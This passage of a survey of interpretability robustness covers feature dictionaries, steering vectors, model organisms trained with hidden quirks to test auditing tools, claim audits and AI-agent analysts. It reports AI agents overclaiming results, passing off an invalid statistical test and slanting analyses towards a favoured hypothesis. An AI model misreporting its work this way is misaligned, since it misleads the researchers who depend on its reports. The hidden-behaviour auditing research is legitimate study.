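Features in wider dictionaries also tend to fire less reliably on text about their own subject. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, define sensitivity as the probability that a feature fires on new text that resembles its usual examples. To test a feature that fires on mentions of watermelon, for example, they had a language model write ten similar passages and counted how many made it fire. In dictionaries for Gemma-2 2B, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000 features, and 0.85 to 0.87 with about a million. They also compared seven dictionary designs at smaller sizes, and sensitivity fell with width in all of them.

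Human judges rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, close to the 83% for other real examples, so bad imitation does not explain all the failures. However, Tian and colleagues could test only features that fire fairly often and still fire on shortened text. This excluded 51% of the features in the narrower dictionaries and 79% in the widest. The comparison therefore covers the more common and simpler features, and the decline over all features could be larger.

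Testable features usually respond to their subject at both dictionary widths. A claim about one feature still needs its own check, because in one wide dictionary, 82 of the 1,347 features whose descriptions scored at least 0.9 fired on half or fewer of the new passages.

### Training data and the choice of metric

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained four dictionary designs for three language models on amounts of data ranging from 5 million to 50 million tokens, and compared them with reference dictionaries trained on 500 million.

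How much data seemed necessary depended largely on the metric. Reconstruction was only modestly worse than the reference with 5 million tokens and very close to it with 25 million. But in one Gemma setting, only 2% of features had a strict one-to-one match in the reference dictionary at 5 million tokens, and 29% did at 50 million. Changing the seed also leaves some features unmatched, so the smaller sample may not account for all of the 71% without a match at 50 million.

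Ghosh and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the two dictionaries' features will match if the training objective has one best set of features and training finds it. Gerasimov and colleagues' results suggest that this condition fails for some features. When they increased the training data a thousandfold, to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features settled at about 8% instead of falling to zero.

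The choice of metric can also reverse which method a researcher would recommend. Ghosh and colleagues compared random samples of activations with samples chosen to be as diverse as possible. Random samples gave better reconstruction, but in 79% of matched comparisons, diverse samples gave features that a language model could describe better.

### Scores and predictions that held up

Some scores hardly changed with the data budget. Targeted probe perturbation, one of Ghosh and colleagues' tests, disables the features associated with one category of text and checks whether this mainly harms performance on that category. Its score stayed close to the 500-million-token reference at every budget, for dictionaries of both 16,000 and 65,000 features. The two dictionaries also differ in design, so this is better evidence about the effect of data than about the effect of dictionary size.

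Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, tested width directly on small networks that learn to solve equations from physics. For each physical quantity, such as the steepness of a shock wave, they found the feature whose activity followed it most closely over space and time, then averaged these correlations:

| Equation | 128 features | 256 features | 512 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
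| Burgers (a forming shock wave) | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Schrödinger | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

The scores barely changed as the dictionary got wider, even though a wider dictionary offers more candidates for the best feature. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small differences between columns are hard to interpret.

The study was also preregistered, which is rare in this field. After developing their analysis on other equations, Patil and colleagues wrote down five predictions with pass marks and scoring code, stored a timestamped record, and only then trained networks on three new equations. One prediction was that a network represents the separate terms of the equation it solves. All five predictions held, with 23 of 24 items passing. In one network, a linear readout of the last hidden layer recovered the diffusion term with an *R*² of 0.99, where 1 would be perfect. The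 23 comparison networks were untrained or had learned other equations, and 95% of them scored below 0.15.

That readout uses the whole layer and needs no dictionary. The registered prediction about single features also passed, but by smaller margins. In the closest case, the best feature's correlation with a term was 0.69, against a threshold of 0.66 from the comparison networks.

Some other predictions that Patil and colleagues had fixed in advance failed. They expected that removing a feature aligned with a physical quantity would harm the network's solution more than removing a comparable feature. This held weakly for one equation, and the opposite was true for another. They report these failures alongside the successes, and add that an independent replication would be more convincing because they both developed the analysis and made the predictions.

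A new seed changed the features' directions almost completely. Matched features had an average cosine similarity of about 0.27, compared with 0.26 for features from two random dictionaries. Claims about when a feature fires were more robust to the seed than claims about its direction, since the activity of the best features for a given quantity correlated at 0.48 to 0.81 between seeds, depending on the equation.

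An effect can also be robust without being strong evidence about the features behind it. *Less is Enough* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) used a dictionary to find features that a training set failed to activate, then generated examples to activate them. Examples based on a Llama model's features improved toxicity detection in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models by 10 to 20 points. Llama's score rose from 39 to 49 in that experiment, but methods that use no dictionary raised it to between 44 and 59. The paper's full method raised it to 63, so the features probably do help, but the gain across models could have come largely from having more examples.

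### How much of the grid researchers have covered

None of these studies crosses dictionary settings with layers, metrics and prompts in one grid. Gerasimov and colleagues come closest on layers, with 27 combinations of model, layer and width, but they use one measure of stability and vary sparsity at only one layer. Ghosh and colleagues use many metrics and several dictionary designs, widths and sparsity settings, but only one layer per model. Tian and colleagues cross width with sparsity, also at one layer.

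A partial grid can miss a reversal like the one between Pythia's layers. Training dictionaries takes the most compute, but a full grid need not use a new dictionary for every specification. With three widths, two designs, three layers and three seeds, a researcher would train 54 dictionaries. Testing each with two metrics on two sets of prompts would give 216 specifications without any more training.

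### One behaviour, seven steering vectors

Steering vectors vary in much the same way as dictionary features. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) built vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat from seven types of prompt. The usual type is a question with two possible answers, followed by either the answer that shows the behaviour or the one that does not. Three other types add an instruction, five worked examples, or both. The remaining three make the same additions but leave out the final answer.

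Cosine similarities between vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. The lowest similarity was 0.25 among the four prompt types that include the answer and 0.32 among the other three, so the 0.07 must come from comparing a prompt type that includes the answer with one that does not. Braun plausibly explains that a model about to choose an answer is doing something different from a model that already has the answer in its prompt and is preparing the next word. A careful analyst might put the two groups in separate multiverses.

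The seven types were much more alike in their average effects. All of them shifted the model towards the intended behaviours on average, and none was consistently best. Behaviours that were easy to steer with one type were usually easy to steer with the others, with correlations across behaviours often above 0.8.

This agreement did not extend to individual questions, where the correlations were mixed and sometimes negative. A question that one vector steered well could respond badly to another. Depending on the prompt type, 29% to 43% of questions moved in the wrong direction. The claim that the behaviour can be steered on average holds when the prompt changes, but the claim that a given vector is the model's direction for the behaviour does not, and neither do predictions about particular questions.

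### Different directions with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour alone can never single out one direction, much as several circuits can pass the same test. For a small enough change, the model's output is approximately

$$o \approx o_0+\alpha Jv$$

Here *o*₀ is the output without steering, *v* the steering vector, *α* its strength, and *J* a matrix that describes how each output score responds to each activation. If the later layers do not respond to some direction *v*₀, then *Jv*₀ = 0, and adding *v*₀ to the steering vector does not change the output. For example, if activations have two coordinates and the output depends only on the first, the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 5) have the same effect, although their cosine similarity is only 0.20.

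The argument is sound, but the proof covers only this linear approximation. *J* also differs from prompt to prompt, so a direction that has no effect on the model for one prompt may matter for another.

The experiments are less convincing. Venkatesh and Kurapath steered two models with a vector *v*, then with *v* plus a random perpendicular direction. Automatic classifiers of traits such as politeness found little difference between the resulting texts, but measuring the output scores directly showed a considerable change that the classifiers had missed. In the Qwen model, adding a perpendicular direction as long as *v* moved the scores 85% to 105% as far as steering with *v* alone had.

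They answer that this shift was smaller than the shift from replacing *v* with a random vector of the same length. In Qwen it was 27% to 33% smaller. Geometry alone would make it about 29% smaller, even if the model treated all directions alike, because adding a perpendicular vector moves the activation by one length of *v*, while replacing *v* with a random vector moves it by about √2 lengths.

Another of their results points to the same weakness. In Llama, two sentiment vectors with a cosine similarity of −0.54 had nearly the same effect according to the classifier. If one vector made the text more positive, a vector pointing largely the other way should have made it more negative. Perhaps the classifier could detect little effect from either. Braun's vectors are better evidence that different directions can have similar average effects, because they measurably changed the model's preferences.

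### Training the test model

Researchers test whether interpretability tools can find hidden behaviour by using model organisms, which are models trained to have a known hidden behaviour. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) asked whether how these models are trained affects what the tools find.

They made 61 model organisms from two small language models. Each had one of three harmless quirks: believing eight false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military contexts. Of the seven training recipes, three each used one kind of data (example conversations, documents conveying the quirk, or pairs of better and worse answers), and three more mixed the same data with unrelated data. The seventh worked the quirk into the model's original training on preferred answers. They adjusted the training so that models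 with the same quirk showed it about equally often, since a stronger quirk would be easier to find.

They also trained 96 "student" models on the conversations of models that already had a quirk. The table gives the success rate of an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations:

| How the model acquired its quirk | Quirk identified |
|---|---|
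| Trained directly, average | 41.1% |
| Worked into the original preference training | 10.8% |
| Student of a model trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Student of a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Student of a model trained on pairs of answers | 5.6% |

The same tool therefore looks fairly capable or nearly useless depending on which recipe was chosen before the analysis began. There is no simple correction, because the ranking of the recipes changed with the quirk, the tool and sometimes the base model. Adding unrelated data, which earlier work had found to hide a quirk reliably, lowered the oracle's success in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

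Shuffling the order of the training data, by contrast, hardly changed the results, which suggests that the differences between recipes are not just noise. However, Szablewski and colleagues had the resources to run this check only for the baking quirk. The tools rarely found that quirk under any recipe, so the results had little room to vary.

Whether the training recipe belongs in a multiverse depends on the claim. An auditor who reports on one company's model cannot choose how the company trained it, so the recipe is fixed and isn't an axis of the multiverse. Someone who claims that a tool finds hidden behaviour in general has chosen which models to test, so using only one recipe covers only one specification. "The oracle found the quirk in this model" can still be reported as a single case, but a success rate from one recipe provides little evidence about how the tool would perform on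 another model.

The effect of the recipe also depends on how researchers apply the tool. The best results generally came from comparing a model organism with the model it started from, which an auditor of a real system may not have. The oracle's success on the Italian food quirk varied greatly between recipes with that comparison, but was roughly the same for all of them without it. Researchers using a benchmark that left out the comparison would therefore have concluded that the recipe hardly matters.

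## Audits and replications of published interpretability claims

A multiverse analysis can protect readers from selective reporting, but no published study appears to have measured how often interpretability researchers report selectively. The closest evidence comes from people who checked finished work by comparing its wording with its methods, repeating its experiments, or running its code.

### Claims worded above their evidence

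Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. They sorted both on the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

| Rung | Methods | Wording that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | Probing, which trains a simple classifier to read a concept from activations | "predicts", "is decodable from" |
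| 2. Intervention | Patching, ablation, steering | "causally affects", "mediates" |
| 3. Counterfactual | Tests that a component is necessary or a mechanism unique | "encodes", "computes", "the circuit" |

A claim has a gap if its wording implies a higher rung than its method supports. For example, a researcher who patches some heads and writes that those heads "perform the IOI task" is making a rung 3 claim from rung 2 evidence.

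The papers date from 2021 to 2026 and include conference papers, workshop papers and preprints. Joshi and colleagues chose them to cover the main methods, without formal stratification, and have not published the list. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 extracted and coded the claims under human oversight. Of 43 claims checked against the original papers, 84% needed no correction, and most of the errors were about where in the paper a claim appeared.

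Of the 185 claims with a valid score, 53.5% had a gap (confidence interval about 44% to 63%). The gap was one rung for 76 claims and two rungs for 23. The rate was almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space does not explain the gaps. Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate, 64%.

The result depends on who codes the claims. Joshi and colleagues had seven language models recode every claim from the same instructions, and an eighth recode most of them, in effect a small multiverse analysis of the audit itself. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% to 66%. Opus 4.5, one of the seven, had earlier found gaps in 53.5% of the claims, but with a fixed prompt it found them in only 42% of the same claims. For just under half of the claims, all seven models agreed on whether there was a gap. "About half" is a fair summary of the share with gaps, but a careful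 auditor using a different coder could have reported a third or two thirds.

Some of this disagreement probably comes from ambiguous wording. The audit's codebook places "encodes" on the top rung, while Joshi and colleagues' checklist for other researchers treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. A probing study that uses the word therefore has the largest possible gap under the codebook and no gap under the checklist. The coders also ignored hedges, so they counted "may encode" as "encodes". Joshi and colleagues describe the rate as a measure of how readers could misunderstand the wording, and warn against citing it as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy.

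Overclaiming also differs from selective reporting, and either can occur without the other. A researcher who plans one ablation, publishes it in full, and calls the result "the circuit" overclaims but omits no results. Another researcher might try 20 ablations, publish only the most favourable, and claim only that it lowers the logit difference. The evidence supports that claim, but 19 results are missing. The 53.5% therefore neither estimates nor bounds the rate of selective reporting.

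A multiverse analysis would not close most of these gaps either. Ablation results remain rung 2 (interventional) evidence however many a researcher collects. But a multiverse analysis can test the uniqueness implied by "the circuit", because finding a second working circuit would show that the first was not the only one.

### Two accounts of the same small network

A permutation rearranges a list of items, and carrying out two permutations in a row gives a third. The 120 permutations of five items form a group. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks to combine two elements of a group. They concluded that the network represents each permutation as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and scores every possible answer by how well its matrix matches the product.

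Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, rebuilt the same setup for permutations of five and six items and reached "completely different conclusions". They report that typical neurons test simple facts about the answer, such as whether item 1 ends up in position 5. The permutations that share such a fact form a set called a coset. In a simplified version of their example, the first permutation adds 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 to a neuron, depending on which of the five positions it moves item 1 to. The second adds −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, depending on which position it moves to position 5. The sum is 0 exactly when item 1 ends up in position 5. For example, if the first moves item 1 to position 2, and the second moves position 2 to position 5, the sum is 2 − 2 = 0. Five items and five positions give 25 such facts, enough to identify any of the 120 permutations.

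In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks on the five-item task and found that every one fitted both Chughtai and colleagues' description and the coset account. Each team had identified a real property of individual neurons, but neither had explained how the neurons together produce the answer. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how the network's nonlinear step multiplies matrices. The coset account did not specify many of the weights, and some values of those weights would make the network fail.

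The earlier explanation left out that the matrices only swap around a small set of vectors the network has learned. This also explained an older puzzle, which was why networks learn one kind of matrix far more often than another of the same size. A complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the common kind and at least 100 for the rare one.

To test the three accounts, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues tried to turn explanations into proofs. If an explanation is right, a program should be able to use it to guarantee a network's accuracy without trying every input. A program based on the new account took 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.2 seconds for trying every input. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, but guaranteed nothing for about half. On inspection, many of those networks lacked the proposed structure. The coset account gave no guarantee for any network,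 and the matrix account gave no useful guarantee. This is weak evidence against the older accounts, because whoever translates an informal explanation into a program may do so too pessimistically.

A multiverse analysis probably would not have exposed the conflict. Stander and colleagues had supported their coset account with interventions on the network. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues repeated these interventions on a model where that account cannot hold, and the results again appeared to support it. A researcher could have run the interventions with every metric and every sample of inputs, found support for cosets every time, and learned nothing about the alternative. In Schupbach's terms, these tests could not eliminate the surviving rival explanation.

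A multiverse analysis that varied the explanation itself would have done better, since it would have shown that two different accounts both fit. But someone had to propose both accounts before an analysis could include them, and the third, which reconciled them, came from new theory. Varying the training run did help, because with a single network Wu, Jaburi and colleagues might have concluded that their account always holds or that it never does.

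In their call for auditing, Lan and colleagues blame this dispute on inconsistent methods. That seems only partly right, because the two teams studied the same kind of network on the same task, and neither had a complete explanation. Better records of each team's methods would have made the comparison quicker but would not have provided a complete explanation.

### Replicating Anthropic's features

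The Golden Gate Bridge feature came from a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model whose internals only Anthropic can inspect. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, therefore tried to reproduce the study's main results on a public model, Llama 3.1 8B. They used 32 public dictionaries, one per layer, each with about 32,000 features.

The basic results held up. A feature in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" fired on passages about coffee in English, German and Japanese, and fired more strongly on sentences more closely related to coffee. The model continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita when it wasn't steered, and with coffee when the feature was turned up. Turning the feature down removed coffee from a sentence about Swedish breakfasts. Features for regret, for list-making and for phrases such as "would have" also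 behaved consistently with their labels.

Other features fired on text that their labels did not cover. One in layer 29, labelled "references to coffee", responded to the letters "coff" and so also fired on "coffin". Another, labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences, also fired on mentions of a camera's exposure setting. Steering worked best in the middle layers, tended to produce chaotic output in early layers, and had little effect in late ones. The useful steering strength ranged from 2 for the coffee feature to 15 for the "would have" feature.

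Ronge and colleagues present their cases as examples and do not claim they are representative. They argue that a few easily found failures are enough to worry anyone who wants to use the method where safety depends on it. That is reasonable, but hand-picked examples cannot establish how often the method fails or succeeds. The failures are also not evidence that Anthropic hid similar ones, because its researchers wrote in 2023 that not all of their features were cleanly interpretable, and a problem in Llama may not occur in Claude.

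Some of the failures may come from wrong labels. Neuronpedia, the public site that supplied the dictionaries, labels features automatically from the text that activates them. When Ronge and colleagues turned the "coffee" feature in layer 29 far down, the model avoided "coffin" and wrote "casket" instead. The feature's effect therefore matched the text that activates it, and only its label was wrong.

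Two other studies suggest that this matters for steering in general. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports that features chosen for their effect on the output steer Google's Gemma 2 models much better than features chosen for the text that activates them. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) labels features with a different method from Neuronpedia's. With the new labels, dictionaries steered about as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. An earlier benchmark had found dictionaries far worse than LoRA.

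The benchmark's discouraging result thus depended on the choice of how to match features to concepts. A multiverse analysis of steering should vary that choice and cover published failures as well as successes.

### Running the code behind a study

Readers cannot tell from a paper alone whether its code does what the text describes. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, an AI agent that reads a project's plan, code and report, reruns the experiments, and marks each item on a checklist as a pass or a failure. They tested it on 30 interpretability projects, and one human expert also judged each project with the same checklist. The agent found 67 of the 87 problems the experts found, and 51 that they missed.

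The agent, which ran the code, agreed with the human judges on 81% of the reproducibility checks. A version that saw only the written report agreed on 26%, mostly because it marked too many projects as failing.

The figure of 51 has several weaknesses. The same paper's breakdown by category adds up to 68 extra problems. Some of these concern the tidiness of the code more than the truth of the findings: 19 projects failed a check for redundant code, and the agent and the humans agreed on that check only 30% to 40% of the time. The three human judges were also among the paper's authors.

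AI agents produced 20 of the 30 projects, so the overall failure rates are weak evidence about published papers. The ten human projects also had problems. One paper on removing concepts from language models reported attack tests and a probing analysis, but the code for both was missing from its repository. In another repository, a notebook containing some of the experiments would not open. Missing code prevents readers from checking a result, but it is not evidence that other results were better or worse.

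The clearest case of an unreported choice comes from an AI agent that studied how a model completes acronyms. It reported a correlation of 0.66 between the circuit's scores and the full model's, but did not mention that its code had used only the first 20 examples. On the full data set, the correlation was 0.72. The unreported choice was relevant, but it made the result look worse, so the agent did not select the data to flatter its claim. In the same evaluation, an agent replicating the IOI study overclaimed by writing that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, when its circuit had scored −4.2% of the full model's performance.

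One checklist item comes close to testing for selective reporting. It compares the plan with the code, partly to catch researchers who quietly replace the intended method with one that gives better results. Seven of the 30 projects failed it. But the human projects had no separate plans, so Bai and colleagues reconstructed plans from the finished papers. If a researcher had changed the method before writing the paper, the reconstructed plan would contain the new method, and the project would pass.

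### Analyses left out of the record

All of these checks start from what researchers chose to release, so they would have missed a zero-ablation result that a researcher disliked and deleted.

One omission in the audit of claims shows how hard such omissions are to judge. Joshi and colleagues also looked for evidence that each paper's findings had been replicated. Their analysis script includes a statistical test that uses this information, but they commented it out, disabling it without deleting it, and the audit's main findings do not include the result. They may have found too few replications to analyse, or they may never have run the test. Outsiders know about the test only because Joshi and colleagues described their script in unusual detail.

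Lan and colleagues propose a shared public site where researchers would post replications, negative results and partial results that do not fit into a paper, and where the community would turn good practice into guidelines. One of their draft guidelines is to try several sets of prompts when using activation patching and track how the outcome varies, which is a one-axis multiverse analysis. Another is to report negative cases to guard against cherry-picking. The site would still depend on researchers volunteering the results they had left out of their papers.

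Replication projects could provide indirect evidence of selective reporting. Lan and colleagues mention Second Look Research, which aims to produce open-source replications of interpretability and AI safety research in one place. If a project like this chose papers by a fixed rule and usually found smaller effects than the originals, selective reporting would be a likely cause. A few replications of papers chosen because they seemed interesting cannot support that inference, and a single failure may only mean that the replicators used a different model or ablation.

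Auditors may be able to count unreported analyses directly in research by AI agents before they can do so in research by humans. Bai and colleagues point out that agents, unlike most human researchers, leave behind their instructions, plans and intermediate logs. An auditor with complete logs could list every analysis an agent ran, compare the list with the agent's report, and calculate how often the omitted results were unfavourable.

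## Cost and protection

A multiverse analysis shows readers the results that would otherwise be omitted, but the researcher has to compute them all. Seven axes with four levels each make 4⁷, or 16,384, specifications, and an eighth axis would make 65,536. The compute needed depends mostly on how many of those axes require repeating the most compute-intensive step.

### Counting model runs

Scoring the connections takes the most compute in a circuit study. At two runs per score, exact scoring of all 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small takes about 6.5 million runs for 100 prompts. Half of those runs repeat the same clean prompts, so saving their results would cut the total to about 3.2 million. Even then, a new exact search for each of the 16,384 specifications would take about 53 billion runs.

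Gradient approximations make such a grid feasible. Edge attribution patching needs a clean pass, a corrupted pass, and a backward pass that computes the slopes for all connections at once. If the 100 prompts fit in one batch, that is three passes, compared with about 32,500 for exact scoring on the same batch. EAP-IG needs a few more because it uses several steps.

Many specifications can also share a search. A search gives every connection a score, and the researcher can then apply different metrics and thresholds to the same scores. Mahale needed only 1,320 searches for 15,840 specifications, because each search served four metrics and three thresholds. Seven axes with four levels each give 16,384 specifications, but if two of those axes can vary without a new search, the researcher needs only 4⁵, or 1,024, searches. If each search took one minute, the searches would take 17 hours instead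 of 11 days. The researcher still has to run each circuit to see how well it works, but different specifications often select the same one. Mahale's 7,561 claims came from 3,218 distinct circuits.

Varying the dictionary takes far more compute, because each new width, design, layer or random seed needs its own training run. Four levels on each of these four axes require 256 dictionaries. Adding three axes with four levels each, which need no new dictionaries, means using each dictionary 64 times and gives the same 16,384 specifications. At 10 GPU hours per dictionary, also an invented figure, training would take 2,560 GPU hours, more than twice what Bell and colleagues used for all their experiments. Using public dictionaries avoids this training but limits the grid to published settings. Retraining the language model itself is realistic for small research models but rarely for commercial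 ones.

### Running a sample of the grid

Rohrer and colleagues list sampling among the open questions about multiverse analysis, since in some fields, such as the analysis of brain recordings, running every specification may be infeasible. For a simple summary, sampling works well. If a researcher runs *n* specifications chosen at random, and a share *p* of them supports the claim, the standard error of that share is about

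$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 200 specifications, the estimate usually falls within 7 percentage points of the true share, whether the full grid has 16,384 specifications or a billion.

Random samples are worse at finding exceptions. If 1% of the grid overturns the claim, a random sample of 200 specifications has a 13% chance of containing none of the exceptions. Random samples are also bad for identifying which choice matters, because that requires pairs of specifications that differ in only one choice. A random 200 from this grid form 19,900 pairs, but only about 25 differ in exactly one choice, fewer than four per axis.

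A better design for that purpose starts from 30 random specifications and varies one choice at a time, trying each of its three other levels. Each starting point needs 1 + 7 × 3 = 22 specifications, so the whole design uses 660, or 4% of the grid, and gives 30 comparisons of all four levels for each choice. Because the starting points are random, the result does not depend on one published analysis.

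Researchers can also use early results to choose which specifications to run next. *A guided multiverse study of neuroimaging analyses* maps brain-imaging pipelines in a low-dimensional space and samples it efficiently. It argues that this gives less opportunity for overfitting than running every pipeline, and shows which parts of the space researchers have neglected. This works when similar specifications give similar results, so it suits a numerical choice such as learning rate, as in Bell and colleagues' experiments, better than the choice between zero ablation and resample ablation, which has no intermediate values.

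### The reader's work

A reader who spent one minute on each of 16,384 specifications would need about seven working weeks. Judging the options that generate them is much easier, because seven axes with four levels each have only 28 levels to accept or reject, plus any combinations that make no sense together. Rohrer and colleagues still worry that criticising hundreds of analyses may be impossible when each has its own problems, since criticising even one takes effort. They also worry that the sheer number of analyses can persuade people more than it should.

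*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) tested how 48 people interpret the output of an AI data analyst. People who saw only one extreme result tended to anchor on it and rarely thought of specific alternative analyses themselves. When the display included several results, people relied less on the extreme one and ended up closer to the middle of the multiverse, but they found the display harder to take in. Showing nine results had little advantage over showing three.

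The participants were judging ordinary data analyses, so the finding may not carry over exactly to circuits. It suggests that a paper could show a few contrasting specifications in the main text and put the full grid in an appendix. The researcher should choose those few by a fixed rule, since a free choice would allow selective reporting again.

### One success in many tries

Gelman and Loken's arithmetic extends to any number of tries: the chance of at least one false positive in *k* independent tries at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95<sup>k</sup>. But specifications for one claim are seldom independent. As a simple example, suppose they come in groups of five that always give the same result:

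| Specifications tried | Chance of a false positive, all independent | Chance if they always agree in fives |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 20 | 64% | 19% |
| 60 | 95% | 46% |
| 100 | 99% | 64% |

Correlation lowers the risk of getting at least one false positive here because the false positives occur together. *The Certainty Bound* (2026) points out that dependence can also raise this risk. If false positives never coincided, 20 analyses with a 5% false-positive rate each would be certain to produce one. Analyses of the same model are unlikely to follow that pattern.

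*The Certainty Bound* also models a researcher who tries specifications one after another and stops at the first significant result. After each non-significant result, the researcher publishes it with probability *q* or otherwise moves on to the next specification. With many independent specifications available, the false positive rate approaches

$$\frac{0.05}{1-0.95(1-q)}$$

If *q* is 0, the researcher never publishes a null result and will eventually find a false positive. If *q* is one half, the false-positive rate is only 9.5%, however many specifications remain. Regularly publishing null results would therefore remove most of the inflation, even without a multiverse analysis.

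Reporting all 20 specifications lets readers see that one significant result in 20 is about what chance would produce, though it does not reduce the number of false positives. Readers can still misjudge larger counts. Five or more significant results would occur by chance only 0.3% of the time if the specifications were independent, but 19% of the time if they fell into four groups of five and all five in a group always gave the same result. Simonsohn and colleagues therefore compared the hurricane results with shuffled data instead of relying on the count alone.

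In interpretability, a researcher can find a convenient answer by trying several specifications, even when none of the results is due to chance. If a share *s* of the defensible specifications supports a claim, a researcher who tries *k* of them at random will find support at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>k</sup>. Among Mahale's circuits with 2,000 or fewer connections, 19% attributed the task to the early layers. A researcher who tried five of these specifications at random would find that answer at least once 65% of the time. If the researcher reported every specification, readers would see that 19% of them gave that answer.

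### What full reporting leaves open

A researcher who has privately run a full grid can still publish only a convenient part of it. If the grid has seven axes with four levels each, and the researcher keeps at least two levels on every axis, there are 11⁷, or about 19 million, possible grids to publish. Each would look like a complete multiverse analysis, and comparing them takes no further model runs. A reader may notice that a standard ablation is missing, but is less likely to notice that one of several search objectives has been left out.

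Researchers can also leave whole multiverse analyses unpublished. Suppose 20 teams each study a different false claim and apply a joint test with a 5% error rate. The chance that at least one claim passes is 64%. If only the teams whose claims pass publish, readers will see a false claim that appears to have survived thousands of checks.

Errors that all the specifications share are harder to detect. The search objective that crashed in Mahale's grid failed visibly. If the software had instead returned plausible but wrong scores for every objective, the specifications could still have agreed just as well.

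### AI analysts

AI agents have sharply reduced the human labour involved. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, Gao and Xiao (2026) used agents to run 62,409 specifications for 324 papers. The human teams they cite for comparison spent an average of 13 active days reproducing one article and checking its robustness, even with the original data and code. Their companion study of ten papers from a management journal, *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), reports a cost of $28 to $96 per paper and two to five hours of agent time. One agent lists the choices, another rejects invalid options, a third runs the specifications and a fourth reviews the code. The reviewing agent caught another agent presenting an invalid procedure as a randomisation test, an error that would have produced plausible numbers.

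The finance study also supports changing several choices at once. Of the claims that the agents could reproduce, 81% held under the original specification when judged by the grid's own statistical test. On average, 64% held with one choice changed and 47% with three or more. Researchers who change one choice at a time may therefore overestimate how robust a result is.

Most of these specifications are regressions, which need little computing. An agent can write the code for a multiverse of dictionaries, but training the dictionaries still costs money.

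Agents also make selective reporting easy. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave agents a data set, a hypothesis and a fixed estimand, then let them choose the rest of the analysis. They made 4,946 runs with four language models on three data sets, including the red card data. The instructions ranged from describing the hypothesis as implausible to openly encouraging the agent to search for a supportive analysis. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most encouraging instructions than under the most skeptical ones, depending on the data set.

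Most of that shift came from telling agents to look for support for the hypothesis. Calling the hypothesis plausible instead of implausible made only a modest difference, so a careless phrase in a prompt probably shifts results by less than the headline figure. An AI auditor rejected 57% of runs under the most aggressive instructions, compared with 21% to 23% under neutral or mildly slanted ones. Excluding the rejected runs reduced the shift but did not eliminate it, so some slanted analyses looked methodologically sound to the auditor.

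A researcher can now run 200 analyses for tens of dollars and either report them all or dishonestly publish only the best. Fishman and Sekeres, in *Optimal Editorial Screening Under Cheap Testing*, argue that a fixed set of robustness checks loses evidential value as testing gets cheaper, because authors can search for results that pass. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, writes that their model implies the roughly 50 checks in a typical economics paper would have to increase to about 7,000 to keep the rate of false discoveries constant. Hullman doubts that this would make science more rigorous, because nobody has a good theory of how to interpret a multiverse and reviewers would have much more to read.

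Adding agents does not necessarily add independent analyses. In a trial with stock market data, all 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents estimated trends with the same kind of regression. None used the relative-change method that 58% of human teams had chosen for similar questions, although the instructions may have steered the agents away from it. For one hypothesis, 87% of the agents running one Claude model used the same measure of market efficiency, while all the agents running another Claude model used a second measure. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports made their results more alike within each type of measure, largely because the agents copied the reports.

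Agents can also raise false alarms. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), experts reviewed ten cases that the system had flagged in medical papers. In nine, the evidence did not establish that a defensible alternative analysis would change the result in a way that mattered, and the tenth needed further review. The runs may cost tens of dollars, but a specialist still has to decide which disagreements matter.

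Recording the whole search is a partial remedy. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, logs what the agent tries and then tests the winning method on data held back until the search ends. Interpretability researchers can hold back prompts too. This would expose a circuit that overfits the prompts used to find it, but not one that works only under mean ablation if the final test also uses mean ablation.

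### Cheaper protections

Several other practices cost less than a multiverse analysis and protect against different failures:

| Practice | Failure it catches that a multiverse can miss | Failure a multiverse can catch that it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Preregistration | Choosing the claim or the list of analyses after seeing the results | Dependence on an arbitrary choice fixed in advance |
| A few well-argued specifications | Mixing analyses that answer different questions | A defensible alternative that the researcher overlooked or disliked |
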